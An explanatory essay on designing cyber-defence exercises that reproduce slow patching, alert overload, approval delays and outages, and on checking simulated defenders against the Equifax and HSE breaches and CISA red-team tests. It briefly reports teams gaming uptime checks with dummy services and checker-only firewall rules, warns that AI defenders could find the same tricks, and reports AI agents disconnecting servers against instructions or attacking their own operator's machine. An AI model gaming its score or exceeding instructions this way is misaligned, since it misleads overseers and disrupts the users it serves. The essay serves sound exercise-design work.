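Calling the manager early helps about as much as buying an AI that does triage in one minute, and the only downside is some extra calls about false alarms. With AI triage, a person can still approve the action in time to save the first target, but only if they answer in under 11 minutes. That may be realistic for a manager already on shift, but probably not for one who is asleep.

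Whether containment comes in time also depends on the value of the first target. Containment at minute 55 may be soon enough to prevent serious harm if the target is a receptionist's laptop, but even minute 25 may be too late if it is the central account system.

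## How to build these limits into an exercise

Late patches, bad settings and missing sensors build up over weeks or years, too slowly for a two-day exercise. Organizers therefore have to put them into the network before play begins, by choosing each machine's condition at random. Triage and approval take minutes or hours, so they can happen at their real speed during play.

The organizer first has to decide which organization the exercise represents. A hospital group planning its own exercise should use its own records where it can, because published averages mix very different companies. The table lists what to specify for each limit.

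| Limit | How to impose it | Number to set | Where to get the number | What to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late patches | Draw each machine's patch state before play | Half-life, share never fixed | Scanner records for each type of machine | Machines lost through old flaws |
| Misconfiguration | Plant faults in groups of machines | Share of machines with each fault | Audits and past break-in tests | Faults fixed without an outage |
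| Missing sensors, late logs | Switch off sensors and hold back logs | Share without sensors, minutes of delay | Device list compared with sensor list | Time from first hostile action to detection |
| Too many alerts | Add harmless alerts and cap investigations | Alerts per day, minutes per investigation | SOC tickets | Attacks recognized, harmless alerts escalated |
| Waiting for approval | Send requests to a person or program that can refuse | Spread of waiting times, refusal rate | Incident tickets | Times of request, decision and action |
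| Outages | Simulate users and check services | Weight of each service | Managers who depend on the service | Points lost for downtime |

### Drawing the starting network

If the exercise uses a flaw whose fix came out 28 days before the attack, the exposure formula, with typical figures from Qualys's records, gives each machine a 35% chance of still being unpatched. A short program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each machine and leave the machine unpatched if the number is below 0.35. Routers need a much longer half-life than laptops. Servers that one team patches on the same night should share a single draw.

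Faults also come in groups, so the organizer should plant a shared administrator password throughout a department rather than on scattered machines. The defender's network map should have the same kinds of errors as the organization's real map, such as omitting a server at one of the clinics.

Drawing each limit independently would make the worst machines far too rare. If 9% of machines never get the fix, 10% have no sensor and 30% share an administrator password, independent draws would put a machine with all three problems in only about one in 13 networks of 30 machines. A real hospital group that has taken over two clinics may well have several such machines, because nobody has been looking after the clinics' old servers. A better method is to draw the organization's overall condition first, then each department's, then each machine's. There seem to be no published figures on how often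 these weaknesses occur together, so the organizer should try several degrees of clustering and see how much the result changes.

Random draws can also produce a network that makes little sense. Ghanem warned that automatically generated ranges tend to lose the connections an intruder relies on, such as a document on one machine that describes another part of the network. Someone therefore has to check which attacks work on each network, which takes a lot of work. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that experts spent up to 30 person-months on two attack routes for a three-day Singaporean exercise. Their software cut the work to days by trying each attack technique on the real machines and then searching for a sequence that reaches the goal.

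Some of the drawn networks will leave the attacker no way in. A training exercise can discard them, since the participants would have nothing to do, but an exercise that measures risk has to keep them, because discarding them would make a well-run organization look weaker than it is.

### Alerts, logs and approvals during play

To create a realistic alert queue, the organizer can record an ordinary week of the organization's alerts, change the names and replay them during the exercise. The recording should contain only alerts that reach a person, including both legitimate oddities, such as the traveling radiologist, and plain errors. Each investigation uses up analyst time, as in the earlier triage calculation, so the team has to choose which alerts to open.

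If real logs arrive late, the logs in the exercise should too. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) compared an automated attacker's actions with a Microsoft security product's records of what it had blocked. For two blocking rules, the median gap between an action and a matching record was 8 to 24 minutes. When a program triggered the same rule repeatedly, the product reported it only once an hour. Some of the gap may come from matching the wrong events, so organizers should measure the delay in their own logs before copying these figures.

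A program can impose the approval delay by drawing a random waiting time for each request, because a fixed 30 minutes would be too predictable and would leave out the nights when nobody answers the phone. For example, half of the answers could come within 30 minutes and one in ten could take more than three hours. If the waits follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for times with a few very long values, the average is about 80 minutes. The program should also refuse some requests, so that the defender needs a second plan, and handle requests one at a time, so that an AI defender that sends 40 at once has to wait for 40 decisions. Requests to isolate a laptop can skip the queue if the organization allows that in advance.

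This gate has to work in software, because the defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* disconnected servers despite instructions to keep services available.

The program should also record the time of each request. If a defender takes 12 minutes to ask to isolate the right server, the organizer can report that time separately from the number of machines lost while the manager decides.

### Counting each delay once

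Patch latency already includes the time a request waits for the change board and a maintenance window. If an exercise uses measured repair times to decide which machines are unpatched, and then makes the defender wait 11 days to patch them, it counts that delay twice.

When a defender asks for a patch during play, the organizer can treat it as routine or as an emergency. Under the formula for routine patching, a machine still unpatched on day 28 has about a 6% chance of getting the fix by day 30. In a two-day exercise with ten such machines, an average of fewer than one would get it. For an emergency patch, the organizer needs to set a shorter approval time and some risk of breaking the service.

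Alert queues can also lead to counting a delay twice. If an exercise already has a realistic queue and a cap on investigations, alerts will wait without an added delay. Published containment times can replace the triage and approval delays but shouldn't be added to them.

### Outages and users at Locked Shields

Locked Shields has an unusually thorough way of charging defenders for outages. Pihelgas (2019), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, describes the automatic part. Each service has a weight W, and a team that keeps it running for a share U of the exercise earns

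W^U points.

A service with a weight of 1,000 earns 1,000 points if it never fails, about 500 if it runs 90% of the time, and about 32 if it runs half the time. Defenders who cut off that service ten minutes into a one-hour session and never restored it would earn about three points.

The penalty is smaller for less important services. Half an hour of downtime in 16 hours of play reduces a service's points by 19% if its weight is 1,000, but by only 7% if its weight is 10. A hospital could give its medication server a high weight and a receptionist's laptop a low one, which would give defenders a reason to treat them differently.

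Some teams have tried to cheat the checks by replacing a working website with a static copy or setting up a dummy service that answered every request. A team that identified the checking server could also let only that server through its firewall, so everything looked healthy while real users were locked out. The organizers responded by changing the checking server's address every five to ten minutes, varying the time between checks, and having it log in and shop like a customer. An AI defender that can see its score might discover the same tricks, so tests of AI need these precautions too.

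*Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022) describes exercises in which a team of people also plays the users, trying the services and opening a ticket when something doesn't work. The defenders lose more points the longer the ticket stays open, and they also lose points when they ask the organizers to reset a machine. Uptime counts as much as stopping attacks, so that defenders don't benefit from going offline. Even so, most downtime comes from defenders who protect their systems too aggressively, because the attackers usually leave attacks on availability until the end.

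Locked Shields includes outages, users and a heavy workload of reports and legal questions, but it doesn't reproduce slow patching. Teams get a day to learn their network, and *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage in which they secure it before the attacks start.

### What three other designs include

R-EACTR, a framework from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is named for realism in five areas: environment, adversary, communications, tactics and roles. Dobson and colleagues illustrate it with Cyber Forge 11, a 2016 exercise for a 21-member US Army team. Actors played the company that ran the network's defenses and the officer responsible for the network. The team had to recommend settings changes to the company and brief the officer at a fixed time. Software simulated users logging in and sending email.

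The exercise therefore included dependence on outsiders, interruptions and background activity. Patch level is one of the framework's settings, but the organizers of Cyber Forge 11 kept the machines up to date. The framework gives no figures for how long the company should take to answer or how often it should refuse. Adding them would take little work, because the actor is already there to take calls.

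The AI security company Dreadnode instead limits its defending agents' attention, with budgets for tokens, time and log searches. The agents investigate an AI attacker's work and suggest repairs but can't carry them out, so approval delays and outages don't arise. In early versions, two or three broad searches could return 200,000 tokens of logs, more than the agent could handle. A leading model sometimes took two to three minutes to answer, by which time the attacker had moved on. Agents also stopped looking after finding one stolen account. Instant answers and unlimited log searches would have hidden some of these weaknesses.

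Prinos and Brush limited how much a defender could change in each round. They tested two AI models as defenders of eight machines that also ran Microsoft's commercial endpoint protection. Microsoft advises companies to run a new blocking rule in log-only mode for 30 days before enforcing it, to see which legitimate programs it would stop. They turned this advice into a budget of 0.66 per round. Enforcing a rule that had already run in log-only mode used 0.20, and enforcing one that hadn't used 0.33, so a defender could enforce three rules of the first kind or two of the second. Undoing a rule used almost none of the budget.

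This is a good way to fit a month of caution into an exercise that lasts hours. But the test had no real users whose work a bad rule could interrupt, and no person had to approve changes.

The vendor's own automation also complicated the results. Of roughly 4,760 blocks recorded after the baseline tests, only about 1% came from rules the AI defenders had chosen, although the product's hourly reporting undercounted those. The automation produced 111 containment events in one baseline test and 991 in a second test two days later with the same settings. Without a record of which component took each action, an organizer could easily credit the AI defender with the automation's actions.

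### A network of 30 machines

The exercise in Singapore used 46 machines in its office network, mostly Windows workstations. A 30-machine version with roughly the same mix would have 20 workstations, seven servers and three network devices. In this example, each machine has one serious flaw whose fix came out 28 days ago. The attacker starts with a foothold outside these 30 machines and takes over one of them every half hour until the defenders contain the attack or no open machines remain.

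The table shows three illustrative settings. An unpatched flaw or a shared administrator password is enough for the attacker to take a machine.

| Illustrative setting | Strong | Typical | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch half-life | 7 days | 15.5 days | 40 days |
| Share never patched | 3% | 9% | 20% |
| Machines still unpatched | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| Machines sharing a password | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Machines the attacker can take | 4 | 16 | 26 |
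| Chance that taking a machine raises an alert | 75% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that an analyst opens and recognizes the alert | 72% | 35% | 8% |
| Triage time | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Approval time | None | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| **Machines lost on average** | **2.7** | **11.6** | **25.3** |

The typical column uses evidence from earlier sections where possible. The patch figures come from Qualys, and the triage time is close to the total in Prophet's survey. The 40% chance of an alert assumes that taking a machine involves four detectable steps, each with the 14% chance that Picus measured, and that one machine in ten has no sensor. Picus's figure may already include some machines without sensors, so 40% could be slightly low. The number of shared passwords is a guess, as are most of the strong and weak settings.

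Let E be the number of machines the attacker can take, s the chance that taking one leads to an alert that an analyst recognizes, and m the number of further machines lost during triage and approval. If E is greater than m, the average loss is

L = m + (1 − (1 − s)^(E − m)) / s.

For the typical organization, E is 16 and s is 40% times 35%, or 14%. Triage and approval take three hours, so m is 6 and L is 11.6. If the manager refuses and then agrees an hour later, L rises to 13.0.

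Even if analysts at the weak organization recognize an alert from the first machine, the attacker takes 16 more during the eight hours of triage and approval, for a total of 17. A better detection tool would therefore help the organization less than you would expect from its low detection rate. The attacker takes every open machine there 86% of the time, compared with 26% at the typical organization.

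The formula assumes that alerts are independent and that containment always works, both of which favor the defender. It also assumes that the attacker never slows down, which favors the attacker. An exercise would replace these assumptions with observed behavior, but the calculation is an easy way to check beforehand whether the settings will produce a contest worth running.

### Adding the limits one at a time

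A single run with every limit shows how well the defender did, but not which limits affected the result. The next table starts with an idealized defender on the typical network and adds the limits in order. The last column shows the result with every limit except the one named in that row.

| Limit | Machines lost after adding it | Machines lost with only this limit removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
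| Late patches | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Shared password | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Some attacks raise no alert | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Analysts miss or misjudge alerts | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Triage time | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Approval time | 11.6 | 10.0 |

With the other limits in place, immediate patching would save 3.0 machines and removing the shared password would save 2.4. In the middle column, late patching has almost no effect and the shared password has none, because the defender at that point still sees everything and acts at once, so the attack always ends at the first machine. An organizer who adds limits in only one order could misjudge which problem to fix.

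Running both columns takes 12 different setups, since two of the results are the same. Testing every combination of the six limits would take 64 setups. That may be practical with AI agents on both sides, but any human team would learn the scenario along the way.

Random variation between runs is a bigger obstacle. In this model, the number of machines lost varies so much that each setup would need about 85 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of approval time, which is 1.6 machines. With ten runs, the number AISI used on its 20-machine range, an exercise would often miss that effect. Using the same randomly drawn network, attack time and background alerts in both setups would remove some of the variation.

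Dreadnode records an attack and plays its logs back at their original speed, so that each version of the defender faces exactly the same events. Replay works well for testing limits on attention, sensors and logs, but it can't test approval or containment, because the recorded attack continues even after the defender has isolated the machine the attacker was using.

### Limits on the attacker

An exercise that slows only the defender will make attackers look too strong. Real attackers have limited money and staff, and Dobson and colleagues include both in their settings for an exercise's adversary. An AI attacker needs a token budget and should begin with no more information than a real intruder would have. It should also lose its foothold when defenders catch it, so that making noise carries a risk. The organizer can then allow a fixed number of new attempts, each against an alert defender.

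AI attackers make mistakes that slow them down, and the exercise rules shouldn't protect them from the consequences. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes professional attackers using AI agents at the final of a US college defense competition. One agent started installing malicious software on its own operator's machine to see what the software did. Another noticed that a defending team had installed a new program, looked up the default password and broke in while its operator was out buying lunch. The amount of supervision the agents needed therefore varied widely within one weekend. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reports that the organizers of Locked Shields added AI agents to Crossed Swords, their exercise for attackers, in November.

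To save time, organizers sometimes help the attackers. At Locked Shields, simulated users open a malicious file when the attackers ask them to, on the assumption that the attackers could have tricked a real user into opening it. This is reasonable for training, but a risk estimate should include the chance that nobody opens the file.

Shortening the attack causes a less obvious distortion. If organizers compress a six-day intrusion into one day but leave a three-hour approval at its real length, the attacker gets six times as much done while the defender waits. They should shorten both or neither. A simulation with AI on both sides can shorten both by running on a simulated clock, but human defenders can't investigate an alert six times as fast.

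### Human and AI defenders

When human teams play the defenders, the organizer can reproduce many of their limits just by supplying a realistic alert queue. Analysts will run out of time, lose concentration and misjudge alerts on their own, so adding an artificial error rate would count human error twice. A short exercise with the best staff on duty still understates fatigue, but the organizer can reduce that problem by using the ordinary night shift.

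An AI defender doesn't get tired, but it is limited by its speed, context limits and running costs. The organizer should set its budget at what the organization would really pay, and let the attacker keep working while the AI responds at its normal speed. The AI should also do a defender's other work. Dijk and colleagues propose an automated Locked Shields team that would answer users' tickets, write reports and restore machines as well as look for intruders.

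Comparing AI and human defenders directly requires the same attackers for both. At the college final in April 2026, an AI team from Anthropic with up to 32 agents came seventh of 11 against student teams of eight. Two of the attackers concentrated on the AI team while others attacked the students, so the ranking partly depends on who attacked whom. The difference in how attackers treated the teams was clearer at a regional qualifier in February 2025. Claude came tenth of 28, but Anthropic acknowledges that the attackers went after it less aggressively than they did the human teams. A fairer test would rotate the attackers among the teams and give every team the same alert queue, approval rules and penalties for downtime.

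## Checking a simulated defender against real breaches and unannounced tests

A simulated defender can behave unrealistically even when an exercise uses realistic settings for patching, alerts and approvals. Organizers can check for this by comparing it with real defenders, either in a breach that investigators have reconstructed or in a test the defenders didn't know about. Breach investigations usually give more detail, but they cover defenders who failed.

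### Equifax in 2017

Attackers stole personal information on at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, through a website where consumers dispute errors in their records. The dates below come from *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO relied on Equifax's account and did not check it independently.

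| Date in 2017 | Event | Limit at work |
|---|---|---|
| March 8 | A US government team publicizes a flaw in Apache Struts, software that the dispute site uses | – |
| March 10 | Unknown people use the flaw to run commands on the site's server, but take nothing | Late patch |
| March | Equifax sends the warning to its administrators, but an outdated mailing list omits those responsible for the site | Late patch |
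| About March 15 | Equifax scans its network for the flaw and misses the site | Blind spot |
| May 13 | Attackers enter through the flaw and begin taking data | Late patch |
| May 13 to July 29 | An expired certificate stops Equifax from inspecting encrypted traffic, and readable passwords let the attackers into 48 more databases | Blind spot, misconfiguration |
| July 29 | An administrator replaces the certificate and sees the intrusion, and Equifax blocks several internet addresses | – |
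| July 30 | Equifax takes the site offline | Possibly approval, for a day at most |

With the typical settings from Qualys's records, the exposure formula leaves 92% of machines unpatched on day 2 and 14% on day 66, when the theft began. A simulation would have patched this server in time in about six runs out of seven. One breach can't disprove that figure, but the formula treats the missed patch as chance. It happened because nobody responsible for the server had received the warning, so the server belonged with the machines that never get a fix. An exercise could reproduce this by leaving a server unpatched and giving the defender an outdated contact list.

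The March 10 break-in came two days after the announcement, too soon for even a fairly quick patch to prevent it. GAO treats it as separate from the May theft. But patching a server doesn't remove an intruder who is already on it, so some simulated attackers should get in before the patch and stay after it.

GAO reports that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the lapse at 19 months. Both sources report that Equifax couldn't inspect the traffic during the theft. The committee found more than 300 expired certificates, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains, so the fault was widespread.

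While the inspection device could not read encrypted traffic, the attackers ran about 9,000 database queries and sent the data out in small pieces over encrypted connections. Signs of the intrusion were visible the same day the administrator replaced the certificate, and the site was offline a day later. This gap in monitoring therefore accounts for nearly all of the 76 days before discovery, and approval for very little. A simulation with working sensors and an 11-week approval delay would match the total length of the breach but attribute it to the wrong cause.

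*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* recreates the Equifax breach on a six-machine network. A central AI defender secured that network within minutes, but it didn't have to find out who maintained the web servers, which is the step where Equifax's patching first failed.

### Ireland's health service in 2021

Equifax's defenders had no warning they could see, but Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), had several. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, gives the dates.

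On March 18, 2021, an HSE employee opened a malicious Excel file sent by email. Fifty days later, on May 7, the attacker first took over HSE servers, and between May 8 and 12 the attacker broke into seven hospitals. At 1 a.m. on May 14, the attacker set off ransomware.

On May 10, one hospital identified malicious activity on a server that managed its central accounts. On May 12, another hospital reported alerts to the HSE. PwC doesn't name it, but the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies it as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. On May 13, the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed its security team about threats nobody had dealt with. Beaumont's report arrived 25 to 49 hours before the ransomware ran, but the HSE did not open an investigation until afterward.

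These warnings came from people in other organizations who had already decided that something was wrong, so a simulation would misrepresent them if it treated them as alerts in a queue that analysts left unopened or misjudged. Many Irish hospitals are voluntary hospitals, which are legally separate from the HSE. An exercise based on a hospital group therefore needs another setting for the chance that a warning from one team leads another team to investigate. If the exercise has a single SOC that owns every machine, it can't include warnings that one team sends and another fails to investigate.

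The same attack also allows a rare comparison between defenders. On May 13, Ireland's Department of Health and the hospital that had warned the HSE each prevented an attack on their own networks. They faced the same attacker in the same week as the HSE, but the outcome was different. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differed and the attacker may have put more effort into some of them.

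After hospitals reported encrypted systems at 2:50 a.m., the HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet that same day. This shut the attacker out, but it also cut staff off from patient records and laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper. The attacker released a decryption key on May 20, but the HSE had decrypted only about 47% of its servers by June 14 and didn't finish until September 21. An exercise that ends at containment would record a fast response and leave out four months of recovery.

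The comparison also depends on the attacker's timing. The attacker in the 30-machine example takes a machine every half hour, whereas the HSE attacker took 50 days to reach its first HSE server. A simulated defender that lost to the faster attacker might have had ample time to stop the slower one. A fair check has to replay the attack at its original speed, or an error in the simulated attacker's timing will look like an error in the defender.

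### What CISA's testers met

CISA's red-team tests provide a fairer check, because the testers record what they did and most of the defenders don't know a test is under way. Two of the tests CISA has published include enough detail to follow the defenders' response.

The first began in early 2023 at a large federal agency. For five months, CISA's testers imitated several kinds of attacker, starting with a foreign state's hackers. They entered through a web server the agency had left unpatched for three months, and separately by tricking an employee with an email. They immediately told a few trusted insiders about the server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch.

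The agency's endpoint software quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the program in the first email, but staff did not always review its alerts. A fault in another tool sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring didn't flag it. After five months, the testers told the SOC about the test. As far as they could tell, the SOC was not investigating them.

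Some administrators outside the SOC had noticed strange network behavior and spent weeks investigating it without the SOC's knowledge. The testers could see these administrators searching for files and recording traffic on machines the testers controlled, so the testers reinstalled their tools elsewhere. The settings in the previous section include nothing like this, but an exercise could add it by letting the attacker watch any investigation on a compromised machine.

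Once the two sides were working together, investigators couldn't take affected servers offline to copy them, because the agency had no procedure for doing so without disrupting its work. The SOC couldn't change detection rules quickly either, because several IT teams controlled the tools. The system for managing administrators' accounts did block common ways of reusing stolen login details, but the testers found accounts it didn't cover.

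CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a test of about three months that a critical infrastructure organization had requested. The testers first tried to get in by email, but a security control blocked them and raised an alert, which nobody read. They then got in through a web shell, a program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server, which someone had left there during an earlier security check.

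The defenders began to find the testers only after CISA reported the web shell to the organization. They took the website off the public internet but left the server running, and they declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they removed much of the testers' access, until the testers had a working foothold on only four machines. The organizers then told the defenders to stop blocking and only watch, so we can't tell from this test how long full containment would have taken. The testers had taken over the central account system about two weeks after getting in.

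The week before the declaration is far longer than the three hours for triage and approval in the 30-machine example's typical setting. The two periods aren't quite comparable because the defenders had already restricted the website, but three hours looks optimistic for an organization like this one.

In a second phase, the testers deliberately did things that should provoke a response. CISA counts 13 such events and lists them in 12 entries, in three groups of four.

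| Reported response | Events |
|---|---|
| Staff acted | Mass search of the account directory; theft of 1 gigabyte of fake data; suspicious traffic from a workstation; simulated ransomware |
| Only automatic controls acted | Lockout of administrator accounts; new administrator account on a workstation; the same on a server; known malicious file on an account server |
| No response to the event | Scan of the internal network; new accounts with control of the whole domain; stolen administrator account used on many machines; suspicious traffic from an account server |

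Even the responses in the first row were often late or partial. Staff didn't block the domain used in the data theft until hours after the data had gone. Two of the nine employees who saw the simulated ransomware reported it, and defenders then traced every machine that had run it. The testers couldn't see all of the organization's responses, so the last group may include some that they missed.

Results varied in CISA's other published tests. The large, mature organization mentioned earlier missed even conspicuous testers in 2022, but CISA reports that extra login checks kept them out of one sensitive system. The latest advisory covers two infrastructure organizations, only one of which noticed the first intrusion. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CISA stressed processes and communication as the keys to early detection. Of the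 five organizations in these tests, only one detected the intrusion without CISA's help.

### Why announced exercises make a poor standard

Organizers could more easily compare a simulated defender with results from announced exercises, but their rules affect the results. The Pentagon's test office has assessed computer security during major military exercises under a law passed in 2002. Whetstone explained in *Information Assurance Assessments for Fielded Systems During Combatant Command Exercises* that exercise rules usually stopped attackers from disrupting systems, because an outage would distract from the training. Partly as a result, attackers concentrated on gathering information.

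A simulated defender that matches such results might detect spies well but be useless during an outage. In 2011, Whetstone reported that some venues were starting to allow disruption, so the rules may be looser now. Whetstone also found that the Pentagon's compliance measures were not enough to predict how defenders would perform in an exercise. Organizers who base a simulation on a checklist of security policies should expect the same problem.

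CISA's tests also have rules. At the federal agency, the testers left system logs intact, which a real intruder might not do, and the simulated ransomware at the infrastructure organization encrypted nothing. Reporting the web shell was responsible, but it gave the defenders a clue that a criminal would not have given them. An organizer comparing a simulation with that test should give the simulated defender the same clue on the same day.

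### A check with predictions in advance

To check its own simulated defender, an organization could first choose a cutoff date and set up the simulation using only earlier records, such as scanner results, the list of machines with sensors, and the times on alert and change tickets. It would then run the simulation many times and write down its predictions for a test: the chance that the entry server is unpatched, the chance that somebody detects the intrusion within a week or a month, and the time from detection to containment. Someone outside the security team would keep these predictions.

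Testers then attack without warning and log the time of every action. A few insiders know about the test and can stop it if patients or customers are at risk. Afterward, the organizer reruns the simulation with the testers' actual actions and times. If the first prediction was wrong and the second is right, the fault was in the simulated attacker. The organizer should also compare each stage separately, because two opposite errors could produce the right total, as Equifax's case shows.

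Some tests end before anyone detects the attack. If nobody notices the testers during a 90-day test, the detection time is "more than 90 days". Entering it as 90 in an average would make the defenders look faster than they are. The federal agency's five months is also a minimum.

A single test can give strong evidence that a simulation is badly wrong. Suppose that testers take over 16 machines and nobody notices. In the 30-machine example, each captured machine had a 14% chance of leading to a recognized alert at the typical organization, so all 16 would go unnoticed about 9% of the time (0.86^16). This would happen 77% of the time at the weak organization and about four times in a million at the strong one. The result would favor the weak settings over the typical ones by almost nine to one and practically rule out the strong ones.

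That conclusion depends on alerts being independent, which they weren't at Equifax, where one expired certificate hid everything. If every organization has a 10% chance of such a fault, the chance of silence rises to 18% at the typical organization and 10% at the strong one, so a silent test is quite compatible with the strong settings. Staff would have to look for a common fault before concluding that the whole security team was weak, and the simulation should include a chance that one fault disables many sensors.

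Smaller errors are much harder to find. Distinguishing a simulation that gives a 40% chance of detection from one that gives 60% would take nearly 40 tests by the usual sample-size formula, and CISA's tests last for months. Provoking a series of events, as CISA did, yields more data from each test. Even so, if staff respond to 4 events out of 12, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 61%. That range would rule out a simulated team that responds to 90% of such events, but not one that responds to 20% or 50%.

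When an AI model plays the defender in the exercise, comparing it with human staff checks only the limits it works under, such as missing sensors and slow approvals. To check the model's judgment, the organization would need to have the model on duty during the unannounced test.

### Selected failures, adjustable settings and the typical defender

Breach reports overrepresent failed defenses because the public rarely hears about the attacks that defenders stop. Suppose an industry suffers 100 intrusions and its defenders end 90 of them on the first day. If investigators write long reports on only some of the other ten, and a simulation is based on those reports, its simulated defenders would hardly ever succeed. Even the two successes in Ireland are public mainly because the HSE failed.

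Breaches are therefore much better for learning how defenses fail than how often. GAO's report is good evidence that an outdated mailing list can defeat a patching program, but an organizer can't use it to estimate how many companies have such a list. Unannounced tests reduce this bias because somebody chooses the organization before knowing the result. The published tests are still biased, since CISA decides which ones to write about and some of the organizations volunteered. One detection in five published tests is therefore not an estimate of how often American organizations detect intruders. An organization can avoid this bias in its own simulation by testing itself and keeping every result.

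Critics can also object that a simulation with so many settings can match any result. The organizer could reproduce Equifax's 76 days by removing sensors, overloading the analysts or adding a slow manager. Fixing the settings from earlier records and writing down the predictions removes most of this freedom, as long as the organizer runs a new test after adjusting the settings instead of calling the old test a success.

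Predicting the effect of a change is a more demanding check. CISA's infrastructure test included a small example. The organization had an alert for new accounts with control of the domain, but somebody had disabled it, and the testers created such accounts without being noticed. Staff switched the alert back on, the testers repeated the action, and the alert appeared on the monitoring screen. The repeated test confirmed the cause of the first failure far better than a matching total could. It didn't show whether an analyst would have opened the alert on an ordinary night, but a later unannounced test could check that.

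The objection that organizations differ too much for one "typical" defender to represent them all is largely correct. The HSE has about 4,000 locations and its own history, suppliers and legal structure, and two other organizations on its network stopped an attack in the same week. Average settings may not describe any of them. This isn't a serious problem for a hospital group that wants to know its own risk, because it can use its own records and test.

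This is a bigger problem for institutes that test AI models on behalf of everyone. They could run each model against several defenders, such as a strong, a typical and a weak one, and check at least some of these defenders against real organizations. If one attacking model does better than another against all of them, the ranking doesn't depend on which defender is typical. If the ranking changes, the institute should publish the result for each type of defender, because an average would hide the difference a hospital or bank most needs to see.
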